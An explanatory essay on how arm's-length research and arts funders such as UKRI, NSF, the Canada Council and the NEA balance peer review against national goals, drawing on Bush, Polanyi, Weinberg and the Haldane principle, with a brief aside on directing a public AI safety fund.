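# How arm's-length public research funders can serve national goals through peer review

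## What an arm's-length research funder is and how it makes a grant

An arm's-length research funder is a public body that spends government money on research but makes its own grant decisions, without a minister approving each one. Examples include UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together Britain's seven research councils, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The arts have similar bodies, such as the Canada Council for the Arts. Most of these bodies rely on peer review, in which people who work in the applicant's field, or a related one, judge the proposal.

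Governments pay for research to achieve a national aim, meaning a public result such as better health, security, prosperity or a national culture. Expert reviewers know a lot about research, but they have no special authority over the aim, which is for elected governments to decide. The aim therefore has to enter the grant decision some other way, and it can do so at several points in an ordinary grant process.

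### Other ways for a government to buy research

A ministry can run its own laboratory, where managers assign the work to staff. The British government spent £2.3 billion in its own laboratories in 2019, compared with £6 billion on research in universities, according to *An index of issues in UK science and innovation policy* on the science-policy blog Soft Machines. NSF, by contrast, runs no laboratories itself.

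A ministry can also sign a contract, which pays for the delivery of a specified product or service. NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide* (2024) distinguishes a grant from this kind of purchase. A grant transfers something of value so that the recipient can carry out a public purpose authorized by law, and NSF may not use it to acquire property or services for its own direct benefit. A cooperative agreement has the same public purpose, but NSF staff take a substantial part in the work. Grant recipients are responsible for running the project and publishing the results. A funder that supports an attempt at a proof can't demand the proof, as a ministry could demand a bridge it had contracted for.

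To an applicant, private foundations look much the same as public funders, with calls, referees and committees. They differ in whose money they spend and who answers for it. The trustees of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, can back a subject because they think it matters. UKRI, by contrast, is publicly accountable. Under DSIT's *UKRI Framework Document 2025* (2025), the Secretary of State answers to Parliament for UKRI, and UKRI's chief executive is personally responsible for safeguarding the public funds. (DSIT was the science ministry at the time. UKRI's sponsor is now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to UKRI's *Our relationship with the government*.) Ministers also appoint the board and approve the strategy. Arm's length is therefore a matter of degree, and its one defining feature is that ministers do not decide individual grants.

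### One proposal, from budget vote to final report

Suppose a hydrologist at an American state university wants three years of money to study how groundwater moves under farmland, and applies to NSF.

Before an applicant starts writing, Congress has voted NSF a budget, and the size of that budget and its division between fields can already reflect a national aim. If the share for earth sciences shrinks, reviewers cannot restore it. In Britain, Soft Machines sorts these choices by scale. Shifts of billions of pounds come from the centre of government. Programmes in the hundreds of millions, such as fusion or quantum technology, usually start there too. Research councils generally initiate programmes in the tens of millions, sometimes guessing at what ministers would like, and peer review governs only the individual projects within them. The UK government's *Higher Education and Research Bill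 UKRI Vision Factsheet* described a similar division, in which ministers have a say in allocations between research themes but not in grants for specific activities. The division is less clear in practice. Wakeham (2009), in *The Haldane Principle*, found evidence that the government had attached conditions to the councils' allocations, such as a requirement to join particular cross-council programmes.

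The funder then issues a call. An open call lets applicants choose the subject, while a targeted call reserves money for a subject the funder has chosen. The hydrologist might apply under an open call, or adapt her question to a targeted call on drought if NSF ran one. NSF staff can also add their own criteria to a particular programme. AABA's *U.S. National Science Foundation updates for 2025-2026* (2026), a bulletin for biological anthropologists, reports that NSF is focusing more on priority areas such as artificial intelligence and quantum information science. But FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that NSF's biology directorate aims to issue fewer, broader calls, which should give applicants more choice of subject.

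At the eligibility check, staff can return a proposal unreviewed if it misses the deadline, duplicates an existing award or does not respond to the call, under the rules in NSF's *Chapter IV*. The last ground lets the funder enforce a targeted call by rejecting proposals that don't address it. NSF also does not normally support classified research, the development of products for sale, or biological work on the causes and treatment of human disease, and it contrasts its remit with that of agencies whose missions are health or defence. If the hydrologist added a study of how nitrates in well water make infants ill, that part might be ineligible however good it was.

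A programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator on NSF's staff, then chooses the reviewers. Officers used to seek three to ten outside experts for most proposals. After a 43-day government shutdown and deep staff cuts, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025) lowered the minimum to two reviews, one of which an NSF employee may write if the search for outside reviewers fails. Under NSF's *Chapter III*, reviewers judge a proposal on its intellectual merit, meaning its potential to advance knowledge, and its broader impacts, meaning its potential to benefit society. A proposal must meet both criteria.

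So the hydrologist has to explain how her study would benefit people who are not hydrologists. This is the only requirement that ties every proposal to a national aim, and the tie is very loose because the general criterion doesn't specify which benefits count. NSF asks that its projects contribute to societal goals "in the aggregate" and suggests that assessing those contributions may also work best at that level. That seems sensible for basic research, but it makes a single weak claim of public benefit hard to catch, regardless of how accurately reviewers judge proposals.

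Panels compare proposals with each other. Canada Council for the Arts' *Funding Principles* explains that staff group similar applications and ask assessors to rank them by merit against the programme's criteria. A funder can also pursue an aim through its choice of assessors. The Council wants them to reflect Canada's regions, official languages and Indigenous communities, among other things, and the US National Endowment for the Arts (NEA) puts at least one knowledgeable layperson on each panel. According to NEA's *Grants for Arts Projects*, its criteria "reflect the NEA's priorities", and where relevant they cover work with people whose geography, ethnicity, income or disability limits their access to the arts. Peers do the ranking in these systems, but they use criteria set by the funder. Under the December 2025 changes, NSF has made the panel discussion optional, so a programme officer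 may recommend an award on the individual reviews alone.

Reviewers' rankings are advisory, and the funder makes the final decision. At NSF, the programme officer considers the reviews and other "appropriate factors" and recommends whether to fund the proposal. The division director normally approves the recommendation, and a grants officer commits the money after financial checks. NSF allows up to six months for the scientific part and about 30 days for the rest. At the NEA, staff fit the panel's choices to the available funds, the National Council on the Arts reviews them in public session, and the chair decides.

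Anyone in that chain who can depart from the ranking can bring an aim into the decision, so it matters who they are. NSF's programme officers and division directors are career civil servants, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) pointed out when a 2025 presidential order told agencies not to treat peer review as binding. In May 2026 the White House budget office went further and proposed that political appointees sign off on all research awards for compliance with presidential priorities (Vergano, 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*). Under such a rule NSF would arguably no longer be an arm's-length funder. NSF has since dropped its own move to align with the proposal, at least for now, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026).

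For 2024, NSF expected to make about 12,900 awards from 46,500 proposals. If the hydrologist wins one, NSF publishes an abstract that justifies the spending by explaining how her project serves the national interest. Officials prepare the abstract after recommending the award, so it probably defends the choice more than it shapes it. The conditions of the award have more effect. According to a University of Utah summary, they include sharing the data behind a publication when it appears and not using NSF money for drones from certain foreign entities. The drone ban serves a security aim unrelated to groundwater, but it may well affect her research.

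Reports on progress and results come last and let a funder check whether the work served the aim. Under a continuing grant, this check affects further funding, because NSF pays for an initial period, usually a year, and extends support if funds allow and the results warrant it. Staff now have instructions to prefer standard grants, which commit support for a fixed period from the start. Officials can also try to impose an aim on grants they have already made. In November 2026 the US Supreme Court left in place a ruling that, for now, requires NSF and the National Endowment for the Humanities to keep paying $59 million in grants. The Trump administration had tried to cancel the grants as diversity programmes, and the appeals court thought the administration had probably discriminated by viewpoint, as reported in Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End 'DEI' Grants*.

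### Four things a government may want

"Research should serve the nation" can mean at least four things, and the objectives the British government agreed with UKRI in 2025 include all four.

- More research. UKRI is to protect curiosity-driven work and increase spending on it as the economy allows.
- Research on certain subjects. UKRI's portfolio should align with the government's five "missions" and its industrial strategy.
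- Research in certain places or by certain people. UKRI should consider regional growth in its investments and support researchers at every stage of their careers.
- Usable results. UKRI should help firms bring ideas to market and, in suitable parts of its portfolio, draw in at least £3 of private money for every £1 of its own over five years.

These aims need different tools. A larger budget and an open call will produce more research without anyone choosing a subject. Research on a chosen subject generally needs a budget share, a targeted call or an extra criterion. Aims about place can conflict with scientific merit, and Wakeham gives the example of a large facility that scientists might put in one town and economic planners in another. Usable results are the hardest to get from a grant process, because reviewers see a proposal years before anyone could use what the research produces.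 Under the Haldane principle, a British convention in statute since 2017, individual research proposals are best decided after expert evaluation. According to DSIT, the principle does not cover the government's funding of innovation, which leaves ministers more freedom to direct funding in the area where they most want usable results.

### Priorities, plans and mandates

People who want a funder to serve the nation often ask for "direction", which runs together three separate things.

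A stated priority is a subject or problem that the funder or the government publicly says should receive more money, such as artificial intelligence at NSF. Naming a priority does not determine what researchers should do first or how to tell whether the money worked.

A plan is a set of steps, ordered in time, by which chosen research should reach a stated result. A document called a strategy may not contain a plan in this sense. UKRI's 2025 objectives list desired results, including a number and a deadline for private investment, but not the sequence of research that would produce them.

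A mandate is a duty to pursue a given result or spend in a given way, placed on the funder by law or ministerial instruction. The UK Parliament's *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* (2017) lets ministers direct how UKRI allocates its grant money, and UKRI must comply. The 2025 objectives are weaker because the framework document that contains them creates no legal duties.

A funder can have any of these without the others. Council staff could draw up a ten-year sequence of battery research that no minister had asked for, which would be a plan without a mandate. The British government gave UKRI a mandate to pay due regard to cutting bureaucracy, but that mandate favours no research subject. A funder can also start with none of the three. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) gives Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency the objective of funding "transformational" research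 and names no field, and the Canada Council's founding purpose for the arts was about as broad.

### Dates of the main bodies

Britain created the Medical Research Committee in 1913, the Medical Research Council in 1920 and the Arts Council of Great Britain in 1946. It added the Science Research Council in 1965 and UK Research and Innovation in 2018. The United States founded the National Science Foundation in 1950 and the National Endowment for the Arts in 1965. Canada founded the Canada Council in 1957.

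### The question for a public AI safety fund

The funders above differ on whether a funder needs stated priorities, a plan or a mandate to serve the nation, or whether a broad purpose and good peer review are enough. Their records can be compared.

A government that set up a public fund for AI safety research would have to decide at the start how closely to direct it. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and includes work on making them do what people intend. The field is named after a result the public wants, so the government would already have chosen a subject, and would presumably hope for usable results. It could then let researchers propose what they think will help, or it could name the problems, rank them and require the fund to solve them.

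## The argument over whether national goals must be stated

Americans were arguing about how far a government should direct its research funder before the National Science Foundation existed. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the country's war research, wanted scientists to choose their own subjects. Harley Kilgore, a New Deal senator from West Virginia, wanted the funder to answer to elected officials and to pay for practical work as well. Their dispute lasted until 1950, and most later arguments repeat part of it.

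### Bush's case for free choice

In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush how the country could use its wartime experience of organising science to improve health, create jobs and raise living standards. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) proposed a national foundation that would pay for basic research, which he defined as research "performed without thought of practical ends".

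Bush's main argument is that nobody can predict what a particular piece of basic research will yield, but some fraction of a large number of projects will almost certainly prove very useful. Since a government can't identify those projects in advance, it does best to fund a broad range of good research. Bush expected progress against heart disease and cancer to come from discoveries in unrelated subjects. He also pointed out that many leaders of the radar work had spent the years before the war studying the atomic nucleus. Presumably nobody would have paid them to do that for the sake of radar.

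Bush also argued that research suffers in a department with a practical job, because it has to compete with that job and the department is under constant pressure to produce tangible results. He therefore wanted an independent agency that had stable funds and could commit money for five years or more. It would run no laboratories and would leave the method and scope of research to the universities.

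Bush did state national goals, though, on disease, security and employment. He asked for a national science policy and wanted Congress to earmark money for separate divisions of medicine, natural science and defence. He also praised the government's wartime work on penicillin, which reached the troops in time because officials coordinated its development. He thought officials could speed up the development of a drug that scientists had already discovered, provided they didn't dictate how each laboratory did its work. His views therefore give little support to the idea that a government should fund research and have no further role in it.

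### Kilgore's rival plan and the 1950 Act

Kilgore had introduced his first bill for a science agency in 1942. According to *The National Science Foundation* (Mazuzan, 1994), a short history by the agency's historian, Bush arranged for Roosevelt to request a report partly to counter that bill. Kilgore wanted an agency that supported applied as well as basic research, included the social sciences, spread its money across the country and answered to political authority. AEI's *To reshape federal science funding, lawmakers should look to the past* contrasts the two men more sharply, saying that Bush favored basic science and Kilgore favored applied research on practical problems.

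By 1946 Kilgore and Bush largely agreed on what to fund. Kilgore's subcommittee had heard 100 witnesses in joint hearings, and the Senate Committee on Military Affairs published its findings in *National Science Foundation* (1946). The senators called support for all basic sciences the "primary need". They noted that only a seventh of the roughly $270 million the country spent on research in 1938 had gone to basic work, and that penicillin, DDT and the sulfa drugs had all begun in Europe.

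The remaining disputes were mostly about control. Under the Senate bill, the president would appoint the agency's administrator, at least 25 percent of its funds would be shared among the states, and the results of publicly funded research would be freely available. Bush wanted a board of nine to appoint the director. He proposed no formula for dividing funds among the states, and he would normally have let universities keep their patents as long as the government got a free licence. Liberal and left-wing scientists backed presidential control because they wanted the agency's goals to be decided democratically, as the historian Jessica Wang explains in JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace*.

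In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to Bush's design. It gave the agency's powers to 24 part-time members who had to meet only once a year. They would choose an executive committee of nine, which would normally appoint the director. President Truman vetoed the bill. In his veto message (Truman Library, 1947), he objected that the foundation would be "divorced from control by the people", since the president could not hold its director responsible. He also saw a conflict of interest, because most members would work for institutions eligible for the grants. Truman was happy to have eminent scientists as part-time advisers, but he wanted full-time officials to carry the responsibility.

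The House passed a new bill by 247 votes to 126 in March 1950, according to NSF, and Truman signed the final Act that May. Kilgore's side won on control, since the president now appointed both the director and the 24-member board. Its only gain on geography was a phrase requiring the agency to avoid "undue concentration" of funds. The words "other sciences" allowed NSF to include the social sciences but did not require it to. Bush's side won an agency for basic research, with academic scientists dominating the board and scientific merit as the main test of a proposal.

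Some of Kilgore's points later became policy. Congress explicitly added social science to NSF's remit in 1968, and in 1979 NSF began a programme for states that won little research money, as its former director France Córdova recounts in a foreword to Bush's report.

Truman said in his signing statement that there had never been significant disagreement about the objective, only about the means (Truman Library, 1950). That seems right if the objective was more and better science, but the choice of means determined who could later decide what the science was for.

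Neither man got the large central funder he had wanted. During the five years of argument, the Atomic Energy Commission had taken over much of physics, the National Institutes of Health had taken over medicine, and the Office of Naval Research had built close ties with universities. Bush had proposed $33.5 million for the foundation's first year, but NSF's first real budget, for 1952, was $3.5 million. Most federal money for basic research therefore came from agencies with a practical mission, which makes it hard to credit America's postwar science to Bush's model alone. This history doesn't support tight direction either, because the naval office paid for a great deal of unclassified research with little bearing on the navy. According to Mazuzan, NSF later copied many of the naval office's methods.

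### Polanyi on how scientists coordinate

Bush asserted that free choice produces progress but said little about how thousands of researchers, each following their own curiosity, avoid wasting their efforts. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, offered an explanation.

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, imagines a group of helpers who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few of the pieces will fit together. If each works alone on a full duplicate set, the group will be hardly faster than its best member. The quickest method is for everyone to work on the same puzzle in sight of the others. Whenever one helper fits a piece, the rest look for the next step it makes possible, and whoever is best placed takes that step. If a supervisor directed every move, the group could take only the steps that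 one person could see.

Scientists do the same through publication. Each reads what others have found and picks a problem that those results have opened up and that suits their abilities. Polanyi called this mutual adjustment. He thought markets were a special case of it, in which people adjust to prices as scientists adjust to published results.

A funder still has to divide money between fields, though no scientist understands more than a small part of science. Polanyi's answer is that scientists' areas of competence overlap. A physicist can judge some chemistry and a chemist some biology, and a chain of such overlaps keeps standards roughly comparable even between distant fields. A funder that follows those standards can move money from fields that are producing little to the "growing points" where distinguished people are making discoveries.

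The standards are plausibility, scientific value and originality. Scientific value combines accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge and the intrinsic interest of the subject. Usefulness is not one of the standards. Polanyi thought practical benefits were too unpredictable to aim at, and concluded, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." He gave his own failure to foresee such benefits as an example. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about the technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of any, a few months before the atomic bomb exploded.

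The story supports him only up to a point. Einstein could not have foreseen the bomb in 1905, and a funder looking for weapons would have had no reason to back his work. But by 1945 a government had chosen a goal, gathered physicists and built the bomb. The outcome was much more predictable by the end of the process than at the start.

Polanyi also drew evidence from British administration. In 1945 the University Grants Committee, which distributed state money to universities, asked the Royal Society for lists of neglected subjects that deserved preference. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee and found its list "vague and trivial". After a year the Society sent universities a letter singling out seven proposals for new schools of research. One was for analytic chemistry. Polanyi held a chemistry chair at Manchester, but nobody there mentioned the proposal to him.

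He took this as proof that a central authority can't improve on what emerges spontaneously. The episode is weaker evidence than that, because the Royal Society had no money to attach to its lists and no power over appointments. It shows only that universities ignored some unfunded advice. The vagueness of the lists is stronger evidence for his view, since few groups in Britain were better qualified to write them.

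Polanyi's position has a strong and a weak reading. According to Soft Machines' *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle*, the strong reading rejects all outside steering, while the weak one protects only the choice of individual proposals. Polanyi's own view was close to the strong reading, but he made exceptions for industrial and government laboratories and for emergencies in which scientists willingly turn to public tasks. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes his warnings seriously but favors a more moderate form of his main conclusions.

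### Weinberg and Sarewitz on outside goals

Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, responded to this view in *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963). He divided the grounds for funding a field into internal and external criteria. The internal criteria, which experts in the field can judge, are whether the field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent.

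Weinberg's external criteria concern what a field offers people outside it. Technological merit is its value for practical purposes, and social merit is its value for human welfare, including health, defence and national prestige. Scientific merit is how much it illuminates neighbouring sciences. He thought external criteria should carry more weight when a government chooses between expensive fields, because experts tend to judge their own field ready and its researchers able. He rated molecular biology highly on these criteria and high-energy physics much lower.

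Polanyi's chain of overlapping experts can judge fields on one of the three external criteria, since neighbouring scientists are well placed to say how much a field has helped their own, but it has no obvious way to judge them on the other two. A chemist may know whether particle physics has helped chemistry, but she has no special knowledge of whether the country needs better batteries more than new vaccines.

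Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, attacked both Bush's history and his reasoning. In *Saving Science* (2016) he argued that computers, jet aircraft, satellites and the internet owed much to a military that wanted particular technologies and kept scientists working near the people who would use them. He regarded the claim that free curiosity had produced them as a flattering story told afterwards. He added that research judged only by other researchers can go wrong for years, whereas a technology's failure is visible. Britain's Rothschild report of 1971 had already used a related idea when it treated government departments as customers for applied research.

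Sarewitz's account of how those technologies arose is persuasive, but his examples are successes chosen in hindsight. The American military also had a very large budget and the ability to buy and test the product, both of which most civilian funders lack. A research council that names "clean energy" as a priority has neither, so it may copy the military's practice of setting goals without the means that made it effective.

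### What a government cannot see

Economists call situations like this principal-agent problems. A principal hires an agent to do something the principal can't do or easily check, and the agent has interests of its own. Dietmar Braun's *Who Governs Intermediary Agencies?* (1993) and David Guston's *Principal-Agent Theory and the Structure of Science Policy* (1996) applied the idea to research funding.

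Before a grant, a minister can't tell which of two cell biology proposals is better, or which applicant is exaggerating. After the grant, the minister can't easily tell whether a disappointing result came from bad luck, poor work or an undisclosed switch to a different project. Delegating to a funder that uses expert reviewers helps with these problems because the reviewers can see much of what the minister can't.

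Delegation also protects research from ministers' short-term temptations. Soft Machines compares it to giving a central bank control of interest rates. A minister who can pick projects may pick the ones that win votes in marginal seats, and a minister who recognises this temptation may prefer to give up the power.

The drawback is that the experts belong to the group receiving the money. Braun stressed that the funder stands between the government and scientists, and depends on scientists for advice, reviews and cooperation, which gives it reasons to take their side. Truman had made much the same complaint in 1947, when he objected to a board drawn from likely grantees.

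NSF's founding Act of 1950 required the agency to develop a national policy for basic research and to evaluate other agencies' research programmes. The president's budget office wanted it to do both. Alan Waterman, the first director, worried that established agencies would resent the scrutiny, and argued that the law gave him too little authority over them. He and a board dominated by academics put their effort into grants and graduate education, which were also legal duties. Waterman may have been right about the politics, but the agency still chose the duties that academic scientists liked best, even though the law also required the others.

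Stating a goal solves only part of this problem. If Parliament asks for research on dementia, it can count how much of the money went to dementia, but it still can't judge whether the research was good or whether other research would have helped patients more. The count may even mislead, because applicants can describe their existing work as dementia research.

### Where Polanyi's argument fails

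Polanyi's mechanism will serve the nation if able people already work on the problems that matter, or want to, and if nobody needs the answer by a particular date.

His rule that money should follow distinguished scientists gives little to a subject that has none, however important the subject is. He defended Manchester's physics appointments on this ground, saying that the university would have been wrong to consider subjects without people of comparable ability. The rule is sensible for a university filling one chair, but a country facing a new disease would have to wait until someone became distinguished in studying it without much support.

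Bush thought the real limit on research was the number of trained people. He estimated that, because of the war, about 150,000 fewer students had earned bachelor's degrees in science and technology, and he proposed scholarships and fellowships to make up the shortage. These increase the supply of able applicants without anyone having to choose which subjects to favor, which helps with a general shortage. They do much less for a shortage in one neglected field, because the new graduates will probably go where the professors and the prestige are.

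Even when there are plenty of able scientists, their interests may differ from the public's. The jigsaw analogy obscures this because the helpers and the owner who hired them all want the whole puzzle finished. If the owner urgently needed the bottom left corner, which is all blue sky, helpers who placed whichever piece they could fit fastest would finish the puzzle efficiently but leave the sky until last. Bush conceded something similar when he listed housing, public health and agriculture among the areas that would receive too little attention without active government support.

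The deadline condition fails most clearly in war, as the penicillin programme showed. But according to the Senate Committee on Military Affairs, American scientists did practically no basic research during the war, and one witness said the war effort had depleted the stock of knowledge it drew on. A deadline is therefore a good reason to direct research when the underlying discovery has been made, but otherwise researchers may only be rushed without knowing what to pursue.

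### Where the case for priorities fails

Setting a priority requires knowing which problems matter and which of them research can currently solve. The first is often easy to establish. Heart disease was obviously important in 1945, when diseases of the heart and circulation, counted broadly, caused 45 percent of American deaths. It was much harder to know which research would reduce those deaths, and Bush thought the useful research might be in some apparently irrelevant part of chemistry. Weinberg's test of whether a field is ready for exploitation addresses this second question, but he left the judgment to experts in the field, who have the strongest reason to say yes.

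Politicians can also get the first question wrong, or answer it for reasons unrelated to the national interest. Polanyi's extreme example was the Soviet Union, which stopped genetics research for 25 years. Soft Machines gives a milder one, in which the British government decided both to create a new graphene centre and to put it in Manchester. A competition would very likely have chosen Manchester too, since the scientists who had won a Nobel prize for their graphene work were there. The Soft Machines author, who sat on a research council's board at the time, thinks governments may steer research if they can state a clear strategic purpose. He regards ordering whole areas to go unfunded as the more serious danger.

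A priority can also change faster than research does. In 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, presented the Genesis Mission, a $5 billion programme to use artificial intelligence in science, as a renewal of Bush's intentions. Riddle reports in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* that the administration had terminated or frozen thousands of grants that it said did not match its priorities. Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, lost the chance to renew one federal grant in January and later won money from the new programme. His laboratory was already writing AI algorithms to design genomes, so he could write a proposal that fitted the programme. A good scientist whose work did not involve AI would have had a harder time, however valuable that work was.

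### What each side predicts

Both arguments have implications for how actual funders should perform. The table puts them in terms of the tools a funder can use.

| What the funder does | Expected if Bush and Polanyi are right | Expected if the advocates of stated goals are right |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a broad purpose and runs open calls | Able applicants find useful problems, including some that no official would have listed | Money gathers in established fields and places, and neglected problems stay neglected |
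| Gives a named subject a larger share of the budget | Weaker projects win grants, and researchers relabel existing work | New people enter the subject, and quality holds up as it grows |
| Asks reviewers to score national benefit | The scores say little about which projects later prove useful | The scores pick out useful projects that scientific merit alone would miss |
| Runs a targeted call or a managed programme with a deadline | It succeeds mainly where the basic discovery already exists | It also brings forward discoveries that open calls would have reached late or never |

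A funder can mix these tools, as UKRI did in 2026 when it divided its budget between curiosity-driven research and government priorities. The two columns may therefore both be right about different parts of the same organisation.

Funding many projects on a priority subject is weak evidence for either side. Isaacs would count as a success for the Genesis Mission on any list of funded projects, yet he was doing this kind of work before it existed. It is more useful to know whether researchers changed what they worked on, and whether anyone outside the field benefited more than they would have from an open call with the same money. Few funders have deliberately made that comparison, so most of the evidence has to come from places where the rules changed or where similar funders made different choices.

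## Who can overrule the funder: appointments, budgets and the final signature

A government that dislikes what its research funder supports can intervene without changing peer review. It can replace the people who run the funder, cut its budget, order it to spend differently, or refuse to approve a particular grant. These powers are separate and often held by different people or bodies, so a funder can be well protected against one but exposed to another.

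These powers also differ in speed and reach. Appointments change a funder slowly if board members serve long, staggered terms and the government can't dismiss them early. An annual budget lets politicians punish a funder every year, even though its projects run for three or five years. A direction can move hundreds of millions of pounds at once, but it usually leaves a public record. Only the power to sign each award reaches a single project, so it competes most directly with the judgment of expert reviewers.

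### Who holds the powers

The table compares four funders already introduced with the Australian Research Council (ARC), which runs Australia's main competitive grants for university research outside medicine.

| Funder | Who appoints its leaders | Who sets the budget, and for how long | Who may issue directions | Who approves each award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation | The minister appoints the board | Ministers, usually for several years after a spending review | The minister, on how UKRI allocates and spends its grant | UKRI's research councils |
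| Canada Council for the Arts | The cabinet appoints the board and the director | Parliament, each year, on top of income from an endowment | Nobody in general; the Council is exempt from the cabinet's usual power to direct state corporations | The Council's board and staff |
| National Endowment for the Arts | The president appoints the chair, with the Senate's consent, and an advisory council | Congress, each year | Congress by law, the president by executive order | The chair, who cannot approve what the council has rejected |
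| National Science Foundation | The president appoints the board and the director; the Senate confirms only the director | Congress, each year | Congress by law, the president by executive order | Career officials |
| Australian Research Council | The minister appoints the board, which appoints the chief executive | Parliament, through spending caps set several years ahead | The minister, who can block or end a grant on security, defence or foreign-policy grounds | The board, for most schemes, since July 2024 |

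The Canadian cabinet chooses everyone at the top of the Canada Council but can't tell it how to spend its money, while the British minister can choose UKRI's leaders and direct its spending. The table covers only legal powers, but ministers have also put informal pressure on the Canadian and British arts councils.

In April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 sitting members of NSF's board by email, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (2026). Their staggered six-year terms should have made the board slow to change. The White House said the board's powers might need updating but didn't explain the dismissals. One dismissed member, the astronomer Keivan Stassun, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Critics blast Trump's purge of National Science Board* (2026) that the administration could now run NSF more or less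 directly through the White House budget office. NSF has had no permanent director since April 2025. The official doing the job plans to leave at the end of 2026, and senators are arguing over whether the president's nominee needs a public hearing, according to FedScoop's *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote*.

Until 2012 the Senate had to confirm board members. Widder, a longtime advocate for the agency, criticises researchers in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) for accepting the change without understanding it. Confirmation might not have stopped the dismissals, but it would have given senators a say over the replacements.

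The administration has had less success with the budget, because Congress controls it. In 2025 it tried to cut NSF's $9 billion budget by more than half, and Congress refused. Individual subjects can still lose funding even when the total is protected. *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that researchers sued in November 2026 to stop NSF phasing out the office that funds 64 percent of American social science research.

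### Four roles for the state

In *Alternative Modes of Public Support*, the Canadian arts policy writers Harry Hillman-Chartrand and Claire McCaughey describe four roles for governments, which differ in who chooses the art and whose standards apply. A government can play more than one role.

A government acting as a facilitator gives up tax revenue when private donors support the arts, and the donors choose what to fund. In the United States, tax relief made up two-thirds of public support for the arts when Hillman-Chartrand and McCaughey wrote in the late 1980s. This approach produces variety, but the government can't direct the money; American taxpayers, for example, helped pay for the reconstruction of Versailles.

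A government acting as patron decides total funding and leaves the choice of recipients to an arm's-length council, which relies on the judgment of professional artists. Hillman-Chartrand and McCaughey use Britain as their example and compare council members to the trustees of a blind trust. The usual complaint about this model is elitism. In 1983 an angry member of the public set fire to a submarine that the sculptor David Mach had built from used tyres with £50,000 of Arts Council money.

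A government acting as an "architect" funds the arts through a ministry, whose officials award grants as part of social policy. The Dutch government guaranteed visual artists an annual income. This arrangement gives artists security, but the standards of one period can become entrenched, and in the 1970s Dutch theatregoers protested with tomatoes and smoke bombs.

A government acting as an engineer owns the means of making art and supports only work that meets political standards. The Soviet Union took this role in 1932, after more than a decade as an architect, and its official unions expelled artists who did not conform.

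The scheme applies fairly well to research. A state that gives companies tax relief for research is a facilitator, one that funds research through UKRI or NSF is a patron, and one whose ministry runs its own laboratory is closer to an architect. The Soviet state acted as an engineer when it suppressed genetics. But Hillman-Chartrand and McCaughey give only one or two cases per role, so they can't show that the role caused the stagnation or the elitism. A patron can also adopt political standards without owning any theatres or laboratories, by giving a political official the final decision on each grant, though Hillman-Chartrand and McCaughey treat such standards as the mark of a state that owns everything.

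### The Haldane principle

British ministers have the broadest written power of direction in the table, and the Haldane principle is the main legal restraint on how they use it. The principle is named after Viscount Richard Haldane, whose committee on the machinery of government reported in 1918. Soft Machines recounts that the report dealt mostly with the evidence ministers need to make policy. Its examples of research included fish preservation and deaths from TNT poisoning. The report praised an arrangement in which a minister answered to Parliament for research spending while an advisory council of eminent scientists vouched for the soundness of each proposal. Britain was at war, and nobody on the committee seems to have been defending academics' freedom to follow their curiosity.

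The historian David Edgerton traces the name "Haldane principle" to the early 1960s, when the Conservative politician Lord Hailsham used it to score a point against Labour. People have since applied it to several different ideas, from the independence of the research councils' boards to a ban on any outside steering of science.

The councils' legal protection came from their royal charters. The bill that became the Higher Education and Research Act 2017 proposed to rescind them. When it reached the House of Lords, the bill still didn't mention the Haldane principle, but it let the minister give UKRI binding "directions about the allocation or expenditure" of its grants. That power is now in section 102 of the Act.

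Parliament added the Haldane principle to the bill before it passed. Under section 103, the minister must "have regard to" the principle when making a grant to UKRI, setting the grant's conditions or issuing a direction. Parliament defined the principle as the view that decisions on individual proposals are "best taken following an evaluation" of their quality and likely effects, and gave peer review as an example of such an evaluation.

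This protection is weaker than it sounds. Having regard to a principle means considering it seriously, so a minister who did that and had reasons to depart from it might well be acting lawfully. The definition also covers when a decision should be made but not who should make it. A minister who read the referees' reports and then picked the winners would break with the usual understanding of the principle, though arguably not with its wording. The duty protects only the research councils' work, and it doesn't restrict the minister's choice between fields.

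In practice, a lot depends on how ministers use their power. Soft Machines describes Britain's quantum technology programme as compatible with the principle, because the government chose the subject and provided extra money but left the councils to choose the centres and research groups. But while the bill was in the Lords, the same author warned against giving up legal protections and relying on the goodwill of future governments. He named climate researchers in the United States as people with reason to worry.

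### The National Endowment for the Arts

The National Endowment for the Arts has relied on peer panels for decades, but its chair makes the final decision, and panels have been able to do little when the chair or Congress disagreed with them.

In 1989, members of Congress attacked the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA) over two artists whose work it had helped fund. A Philadelphia institute had spent $30,000 of NEA money on a retrospective of Robert Mapplethorpe, whose photographs included homoerotic images. An arts centre in North Carolina with NEA support had given $15,000 to Andres Serrano, who had photographed a crucifix in urine. Congress cut the NEA's budget by $45,000, the sum of the two amounts.

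In 1990 an NEA panel recommended grants to four performance artists, Karen Finley, John Fleck, Holly Hughes and Tim Miller. The chair, John Frohnmayer, asked the panel to reconsider three of them, and the panel recommended all three again. A majority of the agency's advisory council then voted against funding, and the NEA turned all four artists down. The panel could not overturn the decision because its recommendation was only advice.

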